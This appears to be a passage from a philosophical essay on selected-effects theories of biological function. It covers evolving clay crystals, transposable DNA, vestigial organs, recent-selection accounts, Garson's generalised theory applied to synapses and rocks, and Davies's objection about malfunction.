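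The weak theorist can avoid imaginary alternatives by tracing what actually happened on the way to reproduction. But Millikan points out that a great deal happens on the way. Kittens chase their tails, and people sometimes lie awake for a few minutes listening to their hearts thump. The theorist still needs a way to tell which of these events contributed to reproduction.

The strong theory does not completely escape this difficulty. As Buller's polar bear example showed, strong theorists also have to study how a coat helped the bears that had it, not only which bears lost out. Comparison with competitors does establish that having this coat rather than another made a difference. For the sperm-making step, biochemists could probably show that no sperm would form without it, even with no competitors to compare. The weak theory has the most trouble with traits like shoulders, which have no obvious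 alternative.

### Crystals that evolve

Clay crystals raise the opposite worry, that copying and selection may both be present without any function. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith suggested that clay crystals were the first things on Earth to evolve. A crystal grows by adding layers, and a defect in the arrangement of its atoms can repeat in each new layer. When the crystal breaks, the pieces keep the defect and go on growing.

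In a story Richard Dawkins tells, one pattern of defects in clay crystals makes the clay stickier. Sticky clay dams the stream it lies in, the pool behind the dam dries out, and the wind carries the dust to other streams, where it starts new crystals. Clay with other patterns washes out to sea. Eventually, most of the streams contain sticky clay.

In *Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?*, Bedau (1991) uses crystals as a counterexample to theories that base functions on natural selection. Nguyen retells the example in *A Functional Naturalism*, asking us to imagine crystals evolving in a world without life, where nothing seems to be for anything.

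The crystals meet Millikan's conditions. A new layer has the defect because the layer below has it, and would have had a different defect if that layer had been different. Stickiness was selected for because it dams streams, and competing patterns did worse. So on her definition, the sticky pattern has the function of damming streams. Neander's definition avoids this result because it applies only to parts of organisms, and Godfrey-Smith's probably avoids it because it requires a larger biological system.

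Nguyen considers the reply that definitions like Millikan's should also require the item to be part of a living thing. This would exclude the crystals, but it would also exclude words and can openers, which Millikan wanted to cover. It would also make functions depend on what counts as alive, and Nguyen notes that Bedau himself later defended an account of life on which crystals of this kind are alive. It is also unclear why life should matter here if copying and selection explain functions everywhere else.

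Another reply is that the crystals lack functions because nothing is good or bad for a crystal. Nguyen is sympathetic to this reply, since he thinks claims about function are partly claims about value. Someone who wants selection to replace talk of value in biology cannot give it.

The remaining option is to accept that the sticky pattern has a function. This is easier for Millikan than for Neander, who is trying to capture what biologists mean. Millikan says that we might not recognise some possible cases of proper function offhand, just as people might fail to recognise water in a strange setting. She would then have to explain our reluctance to say that clay has functions by saying that we have never met clay that evolves. That is not unreasonable for an example this far from ordinary experience, but it means that "function" loses its special connection with life.

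### DNA that copies itself within a genome

Transposable elements are DNA sequences that can move to other places in the same genome or insert copies of themselves there. They and their remains make up nearly half of human DNA. One common human element, LINE-1, encodes a protein that makes a new DNA copy of it and inserts the copy elsewhere. The new sequence matches the old one because the old one determined it, so the copies form a first-order family.

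An element like this can spread even if it harms its carriers. Suppose an animal has one copy, which half of its sperm or eggs would normally carry. If the element inserts a second copy into an unrelated chromosome before the sperm or eggs form, three-quarters of them will carry at least one. If it also reduces the animal's number of offspring by a tenth, it still reaches 0.9 × 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.35 times as many offspring as a harmless gene that cannot copy itself. In 1980, two pairs of biologists, Ford Doolittle with Carmen Sapienza and Leslie Orgel with Francis Crick, argued that much DNA may persist for this reason, without benefiting the organism.

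On any definition that requires a function to contribute to the animal's fitness, copying itself is not the function of a transposable element at the level of the animal. Godfrey-Smith denies a function to the segregation distorter gene for the same reason. But Buller says that both his weak theory and Godfrey-Smith's version of the strong theory are neutral about whether a stretch of DNA can itself be a system with fitness, which he leaves to biologists to decide.

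If a transposable element can be such a system, its parts can have functions. The instructions for the copying protein helped earlier elements to multiply, so their function is to get the element copied. The whole element may still have no function in the animal, just as a tapeworm has no function in the gut even though its hooks have the function of holding on there.

Even within the genome, functions depend on which element is being copied. Alu, another human element, has over a million copies but no instructions for a copying protein, so it relies on LINE-1's. Copying Alu does not benefit LINE-1, so it is a side effect of LINE-1's protein and not one of its functions. If Alu also counts as a system with fitness, the features of Alu that attract the protein have the function of getting Alu copied.

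Some of these sequences have gained new functions through selection among animals. The proteins that cut and rejoin antibody genes in our immune cells evolved from those of an ancient transposable element. The ancestral proteins moved the element around by cutting DNA. The present proteins help the body make many different antibodies, and because this has long benefited animals, they have a function at the level of the animal that the ancestral proteins lacked.

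The human genome contains about half a million copies of LINE-1, but mutations and missing pieces have left only around a hundred able to copy themselves. The others descend from sequences that spread because they could copy themselves. If any such ancestry is enough to give a sequence that function, our cells contain hundreds of thousands of sequences that are failing to perform it, and some have been failing since long before humans existed.

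## How recent and how strong the selection must be

Whole organs raise the same problem as the broken copies of LINE-1. Naked mole rats live underground and have tiny eyes that are almost useless for seeing. Selection favoured eyes in their distant ancestors because eyes let those animals see. If any past selection is enough to give a trait a function, then a mole rat's eyes are for seeing, and every mole rat alive has defective eyes. Biologists instead call such organs vestigial, meaning left over from organs that were once useful, and treat them as having no function.

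In *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, Griffiths (1993) describes how organs get into this state. Building an eye takes resources, so once eyes stop being useful, selection tends to favour animals with smaller and simpler ones. This is why cave animals from many unrelated groups have reduced eyes.

A theory of function should not imply that an organ loses its function as soon as it stops performing it. Otherwise, a diseased kidney would have no function to fail at, and functions would come and go with every temporary change in an animal's surroundings. To decide what a trait is for, Griffiths and Godfrey-Smith count only recent selection, a view Godfrey-Smith calls the modern-history theory. On this theory, hearts are for pumping blood because animals whose hearts pumped badly have recently left fewer descendants. Such selection usually maintains a trait rather than spreading it.

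Godfrey-Smith does not say how recent the selection must be. Griffiths uses a period long enough that, given the mutation rate and population size, a useless trait should have noticeably degenerated. Suppose mutation breaks one in 100,000 copies of a gene for building eyes in each generation. A population of 10,000 animals has 20,000 copies, so a new broken one appears about every five generations. In a population of 100, one appears about every 500 generations. The same organ can therefore be a vestige in one population but not in another, which Griffiths thinks fits the way biologists talk. He also says that Neander had recent selection in mind, although her definition does not mention it.

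A trait can lose one function and keep another. Darwin thought that some primates first bared their teeth to prepare for an attack, and that this later came to express anger. In humans, baring the teeth only expresses anger, so it is a vestige relative to attacking but not relative to communicating. The textbook vestige is the human appendix. According to *Sex and Death* (Sterelny and Griffiths 1999), it once housed bacteria that helped our ancestors digest cellulose. But Capraru mentions a newer suggestion that the appendix shelters useful bacteria during gut infections. If selection has recently favoured it for that, it is a vestige only relative to digesting cellulose.

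### Feathers, from origin to upkeep

Many biologists think that feathers first spread because they kept animals warm, and that birds only later used them to fly. Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, notes that some biologists still thought flight came first. If warmth did come first, the two versions of the theory give these answers:

| Stage | Counting any past selection | Counting only recent selection |
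|---|---|---|
| A mutation produces the first feathers | No function | No function |
| Feathers spread because they keep animals warm | Warmth | Warmth |
| Feathered animals begin to glide, all equally well | Warmth | Warmth, if selection for it continues |
| Selection reshapes feathers for flight | Warmth and flight | Flight, and warmth if selection for it continues |
| Birds with worse feathers keep dying out because they fly badly | Warmth and flight | Flight, and warmth if birds with colder feathers also die out |
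| One line of birds gives up flying for a very long time | Warmth and flight | Warmth, if selection for it continues |

If the function of feathers depended only on why they first spread, even a swift's feathers would be just for warmth. The fourth stage also shows that a trait can gain a function without becoming more common, since every bird already has feathers by then.

In one of Griffiths's examples, a behaviour gains a function while it is becoming rarer. A population consists entirely of "Doves", animals that settle disputes by posturing and retreat from any serious attack. Then "Hawks" arrive, which fight until they win or are injured. If winning a dispute adds 4 units of fitness and an injury removes 10, then in the standard model of this game Hawks spread until they make up 4/10 of the population, so the share of Doves falls from 100 to 60 per cent. It falls no further because Doves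 avoid injury. Avoiding injury became a function of the Doves' behaviour during this decline.

The modern-history theory also fits a distinction many biologists accept. In 1963 the zoologist Niko Tinbergen separated four questions about why an animal behaves as it does: what mechanism produces the behaviour, what its current function is, how it evolved and how it develops in the individual. If functions came from selection at any time in the past, the questions about function and evolutionary history would be hard to tell apart. If only recent selection counts, explaining a trait by its function is a small part of explaining its evolution. Schwartz says this distinction is not very impressive, but that biology may not need a sharper one.

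Capraru thinks selected-effects theorists haven't yet explained how functions can be lost. Ostriches have wings partly because their distant ancestors flew with theirs. If a function is an effect that explains why a trait exists, flying seems to be a function of ostrich wings, however long ago those ancestors flew. A defender of the modern-history theory can reply that functions explain why a trait is *still* there. Ancient flight explains why the ostrich's ancestors had wings, but not why wings have lasted since those birds stopped flying.

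### When no rival has arisen lately

Selection needs competing variants, so obviously useful traits can lack a function under a definition that counts only recent selection. Suppose all the birds of some species have had equally good flight feathers for a very long time. Then there has been no recent selection for flying well, and on Godfrey-Smith's definition their feathers are not for flying.

This may happen most often with the traits that matter most. Schwartz explains that when a trait is vital, selection favours animals whose offspring develop it reliably despite mutations, which reduces the variation that selection needs. He cites an experiment by Stephen Stearns and Tadeusz Kawecki, who inserted DNA at random into the genomes of fruit flies. The more a trait mattered to the flies' fitness, the less the insertions made it vary.

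Feathers depend on many genes, so some birds have probably inherited worse feathers fairly recently. But Schwartz points out that these birds may have died out because of cold rather than bad flying. Their feathers might also have been poor at keeping in heat, so that the chicks died before they ever tried to fly. Similarly, biologists disabled a mouse gene called *Syk* to study its role in the development of B cells, which are part of the immune system, but most of the mice died before or just after birth, apparently because their blood vessels had not developed properly. Selection may therefore maintain the gene for what it does in blood vessels, even if it is also essential to the immune system.

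Godfrey-Smith accepts that if there has been little recent selection, many claims about functions are false. Schwartz thinks this makes the theory useless to biologists, who could almost never be confident that an organ is a heart, because they almost always lack good evidence that selection has recently favoured it for pumping. This is an exaggeration, since some inherited heart defects kill children by making their hearts pump badly, which is good evidence of recent selection for pumping. But biologists have no such evidence for most traits.

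Griffiths's version is less vulnerable because he also counts selection that would have taken place if mutations had not been unusually rare, and he uses a longer period for traits that seldom vary. However, his version does not help with the chicks that die of cold, and it makes some functions depend on selection that never happened. Such selection can't explain why a trait is there the way actual selection can.

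### Continuing usefulness

Schwartz's own proposal allows the selection to be ancient, provided that the trait is still useful. On his continuing-usefulness account, a trait has the function of doing F if and only if

(a) selection favoured the trait at some point because it did F, and

(b) by doing F, the trait has recently made an important contribution to survival and reproduction.

Feathers meet (a) because they have microscopic hooks that link their parts into a surface for flying, and selection very likely favoured at least some of this for flight. They meet (b) in any species that has recently depended on flying, with or without rivals. The mole rat's eyes fail (b). Reading fails (a) because, according to Sterelny and Griffiths, literacy is highly useful today but is not a product of selection for reading.

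One problem with (b) is that we must say what a trait contributes even when there are no animals without it for comparison. This was Millikan's difficulty about whether shoulders are for keeping clothes on. Schwartz replies that we can study how a trait helps an animal to survive, as Cummins would, and that (a) then excludes most of the effects we don't want. It excludes holding up clothes, because selection presumably never favoured shoulders for that. But the terms "recently" and "importantly" remain vague.

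The two conditions can also be met at different times. Suppose some birds stop flying for a million years, during which selection maintains their feathers only for warmth, and then start gliding again. If they don't vary in how well they glide, there is no new selection for flight, but under the two conditions flight still becomes a function of their feathers again. This is reasonable if functions concern what a trait is useful for, but less so if they are supposed to explain why it has lasted.

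Schwartz's account still gives no function to a trait that never had a rival, such as the step in sperm-making that no mutation ever changed. The philosopher Daniel Kraemer takes the no-variation objection further, questioning whether a theory of function needs selection at all. He suggests that biologists in some fields can account for functions without it. A theory without selection would give the sperm-making step its function, but like Buller's weak theory, it would need some other way to solve the problem that (a) solved, distinguishing a trait's functions from its useful accidents.

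### Luck and weak selection

Even when selection has occurred, it may have had little to do with a trait's success. Genetic drift is a chance change in how common an allele is. It can occur because some animals happen to drown, or because a parent happens to pass on one copy of a gene and not the other. Drift occurs alongside selection and can easily outweigh it in a small population.

Suppose that a mutation gives one of 100 mice on an island a slightly warmer coat, and that each copy of the new allele gives its carrier 0.05 per cent more offspring on average. In an idealised population, the allele's chance of eventually spreading to every mouse is approximately

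chance = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

where N is the number of mice and s is the advantage, here 0.0005. This gives 0.55 per cent. An allele with no effect would have a chance of 1 in 200, or 0.5 per cent, because the mice have 200 copies of the gene between them and each is equally likely to be the one that takes over. So for every eleven such alleles that spread to the whole island, we would expect about ten to have done so even if they had been useless. In a population of 10,000, the same advantage makes an allele about 20 times as likely to take over as a useless one.

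Now suppose the allele does spread to every mouse on the island. If cold never affected which mice survived or bred during that time, keeping mice warm is not the allele's function, because warmth did not help it spread. But if warmer coats saved two mice in one hard winter, warmth played a small part in a spread that was mostly luck, and the definitions do not say how large a part is enough. Griffiths notes that traits can spread for reasons unrelated to usefulness and gain functions later. If mice with thinner coats later appear and die of cold, warmth becomes a function of the coat in the ordinary way.

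### Whether functions come in degrees

In 2020 John Matthewson argued that selection comes in degrees but functions seem not to, since we normally say that a trait either has a function or does not. Kingsbury explains and replies to this argument in *New challenges to the selected effects account of biological function* (2023). Selection has favoured hairs in our nostrils because they keep out dust. It has also favoured channels that carry chloride ions out of cells, and people whose channels do not work have cystic fibrosis, which reduces fitness far more than a lack of nasal hair. Selection is also weaker where animals hardly compete for food than where food is scarce.

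Matthewson says selected-effects theorists could specify how much selection a function requires, but he doubts that biology provides a natural place to draw the line, and a line we chose ourselves would make functions depend on our interests. He thinks it would be better to say that functions come in degrees too.

It is unclear what the degrees would measure. Suppose one newborn animal in 100,000 has a mutation that stops its heart, while half the population has thin nasal hair, which reduces their number of offspring by 1 per cent. The heart mutation lowers the population's average number of offspring by 0.001 per cent, and thin nasal hair lowers it by 0.5 per cent, 500 times as much. If degrees measured how much selection takes place, keeping out dust would be a function of nasal hair to a much higher degree than pumping blood is a function of the heart. Matthewson's comparison with cystic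 fibrosis suggests he means how much an animal loses without the trait. But a trait can be vital in this sense even when no animal has lacked it recently, so this kind of degree does not measure how much selection there has been.

Kingsbury replies that there is a natural place to draw the line, because any selection at all could be enough for a full function. Selected-effects theorists already allow a trait to have several functions, and nobody supposed selection favoured them all equally. Her proposal implies that traits have many more functions than we thought, possibly including the heart's noise. She does not find this very worrying, because we can ignore minor functions just as we ignore most of the minor causes of any event.

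She denies that every useful effect would become a function. Holding up spectacles would not, she says, because noseless people never had fewer children as a result of being unable to wear spectacles. But the comparison needn't be with noseless people. If a few short-sighted people had more children because their inherited nose shape held spectacles better than other people's, then on her proposal holding up spectacles would be a function of their descendants' noses.

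Vestiges also cause trouble for Kingsbury. Peppered moths come in a light form and a dark form. In the usual, somewhat simplified story, the dark form was better hidden from birds when soot darkened the tree trunks, and the light form was better hidden after cleaner air lightened them. Kingsbury says that both colours have the full function of camouflage, and that a dark moth on a pale tree is just in the wrong place to perform it. By the same reasoning, a mole rat's eyes could have the function of seeing and just be in the wrong place. To avoid this, she would have to require recent selection, as she notes a theorist could. But recency is also a matter of degree, so she would again have to decide where to draw the line.

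If functions came in degrees, explanations of traits would be little affected, because causes often contribute more or less to an outcome, but medicine would have more difficulty. Some philosophers say that a disease must involve a malfunction, partly so that doctors cannot call a condition a disease just because society disapproves of it. A notorious example is drapetomania, a supposed mental illness said to make slaves run away. If traits have vast numbers of minor functions, whether partial or full, then almost any condition will involve the failure of one. Kingsbury thinks it unlikely that anyone would cite such tiny contributions to fitness to justify a diagnosis. This seems optimistic, since the people who believed in drapetomania would have welcomed a justification. Doctors could agree to ignore minor functions, but they would then have to decide for themselves which functions are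 minor.

Degrees of function are most troubling for teleosemantics, because we normally think that a belief is either about rain or not. Kingsbury argues that extra functions are harmless to Millikan's version, in which a belief's content depends only on its function in inferences that help to satisfy desires. That answers the worry about too many functions, but not the one about degrees. Suppose that selection favoured an animal's inner signal partly for indicating food and slightly more for indicating water. We could say that the signal is about whichever selection favoured more, but then a small change in how many ancestors died of thirst could change what it means. Otherwise we would have to say that it is partly about each, and it is unclear when such a signal would be correct.

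## Selection among things that persist but are not copied

In the cases so far, the things selection favoured left copies or descendants. A synapse, the connection through which one nerve cell passes signals to another, leaves neither. But a brain keeps some synapses and eliminates others, and which ones it keeps can depend on what they do. Garson thinks this is enough to give a synapse a function. On his generalised selected-effects theory, a trait has the function of doing whatever helped it leave more copies than others in its population, or outlast them.

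Garson calls outlasting rivals in this way "differential retention." He says that anything with a function on the older theory also has one on his, but not vice versa.

### The argument from parity

Garson does not set out to show that functions come from selection. He argues that people who already believe this should accept his version of the theory:

1. The best reason to accept the selected-effects theory is that it meets the three demands on a theory of function: to separate functions from accidents, explain why traits exist, and allow for failure.
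2. The theory meets these demands just as well when selection only makes some items last longer than others.
3. The requirement of copying therefore does nothing to help meet the demands, and nobody has given another good reason for it.
4. So selected-effects theorists should drop the requirement.

To see why (2) is plausible, suppose a brain keeps one synapse rather than another because the first passed on useful signals. The synapse may also have warmed the tissue around it, but this was accidental, because the warmth didn't affect whether the brain kept it. If disease later stops the synapse from passing signals, passing them is still its function, because the disease doesn't change why the brain kept it.

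The argument depends on whether (1) is true, not on how closely brains resemble evolving populations, because it is not an argument from analogy. Garson concedes that if biologists sometimes just mean "evolved by natural selection" when they call something a function, the older theory has support that his lacks. He replies that the older theory's main defenders do not argue this way. Millikan and Neander appeal to the possibility of failure, and Wright appeals to explanation. It is also far from clear that biologists have selection in mind, as the dispute about Harvey showed.

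### Learning, antibodies and synapses

In trial-and-error learning, behaviour varies. A rat in a cage might run, jump or pull a lever. If pulling the lever brings food, the rat pulls it more often, and Garson says that the function of pulling it is to get the food. It is less clear whether the rat copies anything. Millikan thinks that each pull is a copy of earlier pulls. Garson thinks it may be better to say that the rat keeps a disposition to pull the lever and loses its other dispositions. Kingsbury objected in 2008 that keeping something is not enough for selection. If someone considers two hypotheses and rejects one, the other just persists, which Kingsbury would call sorting rather than selection.

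By shuffling pieces of genes, the immune system makes antibodies, the proteins that bind to invaders such as viruses, in a vast range of shapes. When an antibody fits an invader, the cell that carries it divides many times, and the new cells make antibodies of nearly the same shape. This is straightforward copying, so even on the older theory an antibody could get the function of binding to a virus that its owner's ancestors never met.

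Synapses compete without being copied. In a newborn rat, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre, but two weeks later only one does. The synapses differ in behaviour, such as how active they are, and the success of one helps to eliminate the others.

A synapse can lead to new synapses without being copied. Suppose a successful synapse brings its nerve cell nourishment, which lets the cell form more synapses. Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, compare this to a woman whose first child makes her so happy that she has another. The first child is a cause of the second but is not copied. There is also no reason to expect the new synapses to resemble the successful one more than the ones it outcompeted.

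Some changes in the brain happen without competition. When one nerve cell repeatedly activates another, the connection between them often becomes stronger, whether or not another connection is lost. Garson says that this process, known as Hebb's rule, creates no new functions by itself. Neuroscientists disagree about how much of brain development is competitive, so they would also disagree about how many functions his theory adds.

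### Two eyes competing for one neuron

Some of the best evidence of competition comes from experiments on kittens that Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel reported in 1963. Most neurons in a cat's visual cortex normally respond to both eyes. When the researchers deprived a newborn kitten of sight in one eye, most of these neurons came to respond only to the other eye over the next few months. The neurons still did not respond to the deprived eye after it was uncovered.

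In the first experiment, activity from the open eye must have helped to drive out the connections from the deprived eye. If those connections had withered only because they were idle, depriving both eyes should make both sets wither. Garson reports that kittens deprived in both eyes instead keep their neurons that respond to both.

Garson argues that a particular neuron now takes input only from the open eye because the synapses from that eye carry visual information to the rest of the brain, and he takes this to be their new function. The experiment is good evidence that synapses compete, but weaker evidence that they gain new functions by competing. Evolution presumably gave connections between the eye and the cortex the function of carrying visual information long before the kitten's eye was covered.

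### Rocks on a beach

Kingsbury uses rocks to object to the idea that functions can arise without copying. Hard rocks last longer than soft ones because their hardness slows erosion by the sea. If helping a thing last longer is enough to give a trait a function, then hardness in rocks seems to have the function of resisting erosion.

The numbers can look just like those for zebra stripes. Suppose a beach has 100 hard rocks and 900 soft ones, and each century the sea destroys 1 per cent of the hard rocks and 10 per cent of the soft ones. The ratio of hard to soft grows by a factor of 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 per century. After 23 centuries there are about 80 of each, so the hard rocks have gone from a tenth of the total to half, even though their number has fallen.

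The philosopher Tim Lewens noticed that the reasons for basing functions on natural selection seem to apply to sorting like this as well. He concluded that trying to separate real functions from merely apparent ones is probably a waste of time. Garson wants to avoid this conclusion, and he relies on the words "within a population" in his definition. In a population, he says, members affect one another's chances of surviving or reproducing. Synapses on the same muscle fibre do this, but one rock's wearing away makes no difference to how long the others last. He says the same about stars, which last longer if they are less massive, and about the clay crystals that evolve by copying their defects. (The reply works for the crystals only if different kinds of clay don't compete for room in the streams.)

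Neander suggested a harder case to Garson, in which the rocks lie in a pile and the waves rub them together, so that hard rocks help to wear away soft ones. To deal with this, Garson borrows a measure called linkage from John Matthewson. It is the number of pairs in a group that affect each other, divided by the number of pairs there are:

linkage = interacting pairs / [n(n − 1)/2]

where n is the number of members. Garson imagines ten rocks in a triangular pile with rows of four, three, two and one. Only neighbours affect each other much, which gives 18 interacting pairs out of 45, or 0.4. We could require a linkage above 0.5, and then the pile is not a population. Garson admits that any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Alternatively, we could say that the pile is only slightly like a population and its rocks have functions only to a very low degree.

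But the answer depends on the size of the pile. Without its bottom row, the pile has six rocks, and 9 of their 15 pairs interact, so its linkage is 0.6. Three rocks that all touch each other have a linkage of 1, as do synapses competing for a single muscle fibre.

Garson can't easily object that three rocks are too small a group to consider. A referee pointed out that the neurons in one region of the brain have a linkage of only about 0.08, far below that of the ten rocks. Garson replied that the relevant population includes only the synapses competing for the same target. But if we can pick out a few competing synapses from a whole brain, it is hard to see why we can't pick out a few rocks that grind against each other.

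*Function, persistence, and selection* (Bourrat 2021) raises a similar problem without piles. If stones are small enough for each wave to lift and mix them, any stone can knock against any other, so their linkage is high. Garson's test would therefore count the small stones, but not a pile of larger ones, as a population. Hardness would then have a function in pebbles but not in boulders, which would be very strange.

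Bourrat also argues that natural selection doesn't require members of a population to affect each other. He cites Sober's example of two plants at the edge of a desert, one of which withstands drought better, and Richard Lewontin's example of two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. The strain that divides faster becomes more common even though neither hinders the other.

These examples count against Garson's theory of function at least as strongly as against his account of populations. Suppose the hardier plants left more descendants because they have a waxy coating that keeps water in. The coating is surely for keeping water in. But if the plants are too far apart to affect one another, they are not a population in Garson's sense, so the coating has no function. Even plants that do compete may barely qualify as a population. If each of 10,000 trees in a forest competes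 only with its ten nearest neighbours, the forest's linkage is about 0.001. Garson introduced the population requirement to avoid giving functions to rocks, but it also denies them to plants like these, which have them on the older theory.

### Whether copying does any work

Garson and Papineau also reply to the example of the rocks by arguing that selection among rocks never builds on its own results. The eye evolved in many steps, and selection made each improvement common before the next one arose. Rocks that survive because they are hard do not go on to compete over some further improvement. Selection among synapses is sometimes more like the evolution of the eye. In zebrafish, a nerve fibre from the eye can grow new branches and make further connections once it has won a place in the brain.

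However, Garson and Papineau recognise that many functions don't need a series of steps. The darker wings of peppered moths arose in one simple change, but many people would say they are for camouflage. The nerve cell that outcompetes others for a rat's muscle fibre doesn't usually make new connections there either, but they still want to say its synapse has a function. So they rely instead on the claim that the rocks are not a population.

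A theory that requires copying has no difficulty with the rocks, since nothing copies them. For the same reason, it handles a variation on Boorse's leaking hose. Suppose two hoses in a laboratory leak, and there is only enough tape to mend one. The first gives off a gas that knocks out anyone who comes near, so the scientists tape up the second. The first leak persists because it knocks people out, and at the expense of the other. With only two leaks, the linkage is 1. On Garson's definition, the first leak therefore has the function of knocking out scientists, a conclusion most people wanted to avoid.

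This is a reason to doubt (3), because copying excludes cases that selection alone lets in, but it is not conclusive. Copying doesn't exclude the clay crystals, or Kenneth Schaffner's imaginary machine that makes more copies of smoother ball bearings. Garson could also accept that the leak has a function and say that this seems odd only because leaks are not parts of living things. But he would then have little reason to deny functions to rocks.

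### Functions for rocks, but dull ones

Bourrat agrees with Garson that functions don't require copying, and he accepts that hard rocks have the function of resisting erosion. But he thinks this function is uninteresting compared with what biologists usually want to explain. In support, he quotes the biologist Leigh Van Valen, who thought natural selection makes beaches. When granite breaks down, its feldspar turns to clay, but its quartz grains survive and collect along the shore.

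Reproduction allows improvements from selection to accumulate. If a mutation improves one animal's eye, the animal's descendants can spread the improvement through the population, and a second improvement might then arise in any of the many animals that have the first. If a rock became harder, there would still be only one such rock. Every further improvement would have to happen to that same rock, so it is practically impossible for a rock to develop anything as complex as an eye.

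Bourrat suggests that functions come in degrees and that we could measure them by how much selection has changed a group over a given time. He expects the measure to be generally much lower for things that only persist than for things that multiply, so a rock's hardness would have a function only to a small degree.

This does not follow from Bourrat's proposed measure. On the invented beach, selection raised the share of hard rocks from 10 to 50 per cent, and the same growth in the ratio would have had the same effect on zebras. The rocks do not accumulate improvements, but the change in their share does not measure accumulation. If Bourrat measured accumulation instead, the peppered moth's wings would also score low, and so would the synapse on the rat's muscle fibre. The synapse's low score would be unwelcome to anyone who dropped the copying requirement in order to give synapses functions.

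Still, Bourrat's position is more consistent than Garson's. If lasting longer because of an effect is enough for something to have a function, then rocks can have functions too, and we should either accept that or require something more than lasting.

### Thoughts about new things

The dispute matters for theories that use a thought's function to explain what the thought is about. Evolution could have given owls a way to represent voles, but microwave ovens are too recent for it to have given anyone a way to represent them. Garson and Papineau argue that selection within a lifetime can help solve this problem, though they do not claim that every new thought requires it.

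They imagine a rat in a place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One of its neurons responds to red things and another to blue things, and both connect to a third neuron that makes the rat eat. Eating red things feeds the rat and eating blue things doesn't, so the brain keeps the first connection and eliminates the second. The first connection now has the function of causing the rat to eat, and its activity represents something edible, or perhaps something red, depending on the details of the theory. No earlier rat needed to have encountered these things.

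Millikan can say much the same using derived functions, which a new item gets from the function of the mechanism that produced it. Evolution gave rats a learning mechanism with the function of fitting their behaviour to their surroundings, so the connections it produces have functions too. Garson and Papineau admit this, and say the issue may not be worth fighting over. They rely on derived functions themselves when a dog learns that a bell precedes food, since that kind of learning doesn't depend on the effects of the new connection. Their theory therefore still needs derived functions, so its advantage in simplicity over Millikan's is smaller than it first appears.

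In a 2019 book, Garson argued that derived functions are of limited use. A bee can indicate a new direction by changing the angle of her dance, but no change of angle will make the dance about communism. Roloff replies that this is a limitation of bees. People may have a mechanism whose function is to form a concept of anything new they encounter and to collect information about it. When somebody first hears of democracy, the mechanism would produce a concept with the derived function of collecting information about democracy. This is a good reply if people have such a mechanism, but Roloff says only that it is plausible, and whether they do is a question for psychologists.

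### The drug habit

Garson and Papineau suggest addiction as a case where only their theory gives the right answer. When something turns out better than an animal expected, its brain releases dopamine, which seems to strengthen recently active synapses. Drugs such as cocaine cause a release of dopamine without any biological benefit, and so strengthen the synapses that lead to taking the drug. Garson and Papineau say that these synapses have the function of getting the drug. They think this can't be a derived function, because the learning mechanism evolved to produce behaviour that brings real benefits.

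Roloff answers that a mechanism can confer a derived function even when it does not work in quite the Normal way, the way that explains why the mechanism still exists. Millikan needs this rule to allow for false beliefs, since a belief-forming mechanism exists because of the true beliefs it produced. In an addict's brain, dopamine strengthens synapses in the usual way, although a drug rather than a real benefit triggered its release. Roloff concludes that the strengthened synapses do have derived functions.

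But he does not say exactly what these functions are. The learning mechanism's functions are to get an animal to repeat what was rewarded and thereby to bring it something beneficial. If the synapses inherit both functions, they perform the first when the addict takes cocaine, but fail at the second when the cocaine does no good. On Garson and Papineau's view, getting the cocaine is simply a success. Many people would find the mixed verdict more accurate. Roloff adds that none of this is a reason to reject Garson's theory, which depends on the argument from parity and not on gaps in Millikan's theory.

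### When one effect is both a function and a failure

Garson accepts that his theory can make functions conflict, since what looks like a malfunction in evolutionary terms may be performing a function acquired through learning. For example, the immune system sometimes multiplies an antibody because the antibody binds to the body's own tissue. On Garson's definition, binding to that tissue is now the antibody's function. But evolution favoured antibodies largely for binding to invaders and leaving the body alone, so the same binding is also a malfunction.

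The antibody's binding is both what the antibody is for and what is wrong with it, so a drug that stopped the binding would cure one malfunction by causing another. This differs from having two functions and performing only one of them, as when a bird's feathers keep it warm but fail to lift it, because warmth and lift are separate effects.

Some critics conclude that functions from selection within a lifetime are a different kind from evolved functions, and that one theory should not cover both. The argument from parity does not rule this out. A corkscrew's function also meets the three demands: it differs from the corkscrew's accidental uses, helps to explain why the corkscrew exists, and remains its function when the corkscrew breaks. But Garson treats the functions of tools as a separate subject, so he can't hold that one theory must cover everything that meets these demands. If there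 are two kinds of function here, a doctor can say that the antibody is malfunctioning, meaning that it fails at what antibodies evolved to do, and nothing about how this patient's immune system selected it would contradict her.

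## Malfunction, norms and whether a function gives its bearer an interest

Selected-effects theorists understand malfunction by comparing a part with its counterparts in earlier generations. On their view, a doctor who says that a patient's antibody is malfunctioning is comparing it with the antibodies of the patient's ancestors. Suppose a man's heart stops during a heart attack. He has a heart partly because his ancestors' hearts pumped blood, and the heart attack doesn't change that. Pumping is therefore still its function, and the heart is failing to perform it. If a part's function were only what it contributes now, it would be harder to say why the stopped heart is still for pumping.

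One of the three demands on a theory of function was that it allow for failure, and selected-effects theorists claim that theirs does. In *Malfunctions*, Paul Davies (2000) calls this claim a "persistent boast" and argues that selected-effects theories imply that malfunction is impossible.

### Why a defective heart might not count as a heart

Davies starts from the fact that selection needs variants. Metapsychology's review of *Norms of Nature*, the 2001 book in which he developed the objection, lists three categories: a broad type whose members vary, a narrow type that selection favours and a narrow type that it doesn't. Among the zebras, the broad type is coats, and the narrow types are striped coats and plain ones. Only striped coats spread by deterring flies, so only they have that function.

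The same reasoning applies to hearts. Some ancestral hearts pumped well and others pumped badly, and selection favoured those that pumped well. If the function of pumping belongs only to the type that selection favoured, it belongs only to hearts that pump well. A heart that can't pump would then lack the function, so its inability to pump would not be a malfunction.

If a selected-effects theorist instead assigned the function to the broad type, deterring flies would be a function of zebras' coats in general, and every unstriped zebra living while stripes were spreading would have had a defective coat. That is clearly wrong, because an unstriped coat was just the older kind.

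### Types fixed by descent

The man's stopped heart is not a serious problem for the theory. It pumped for decades, so it belonged to the favoured type when it formed. Davies thinks an organ leaves its type when damage or disease removes the relevant capacity, but a selected-effects theorist has no reason to agree. The theory is supposed to explain why the man has a heart, and the explanation is the same before and after the heart attack.

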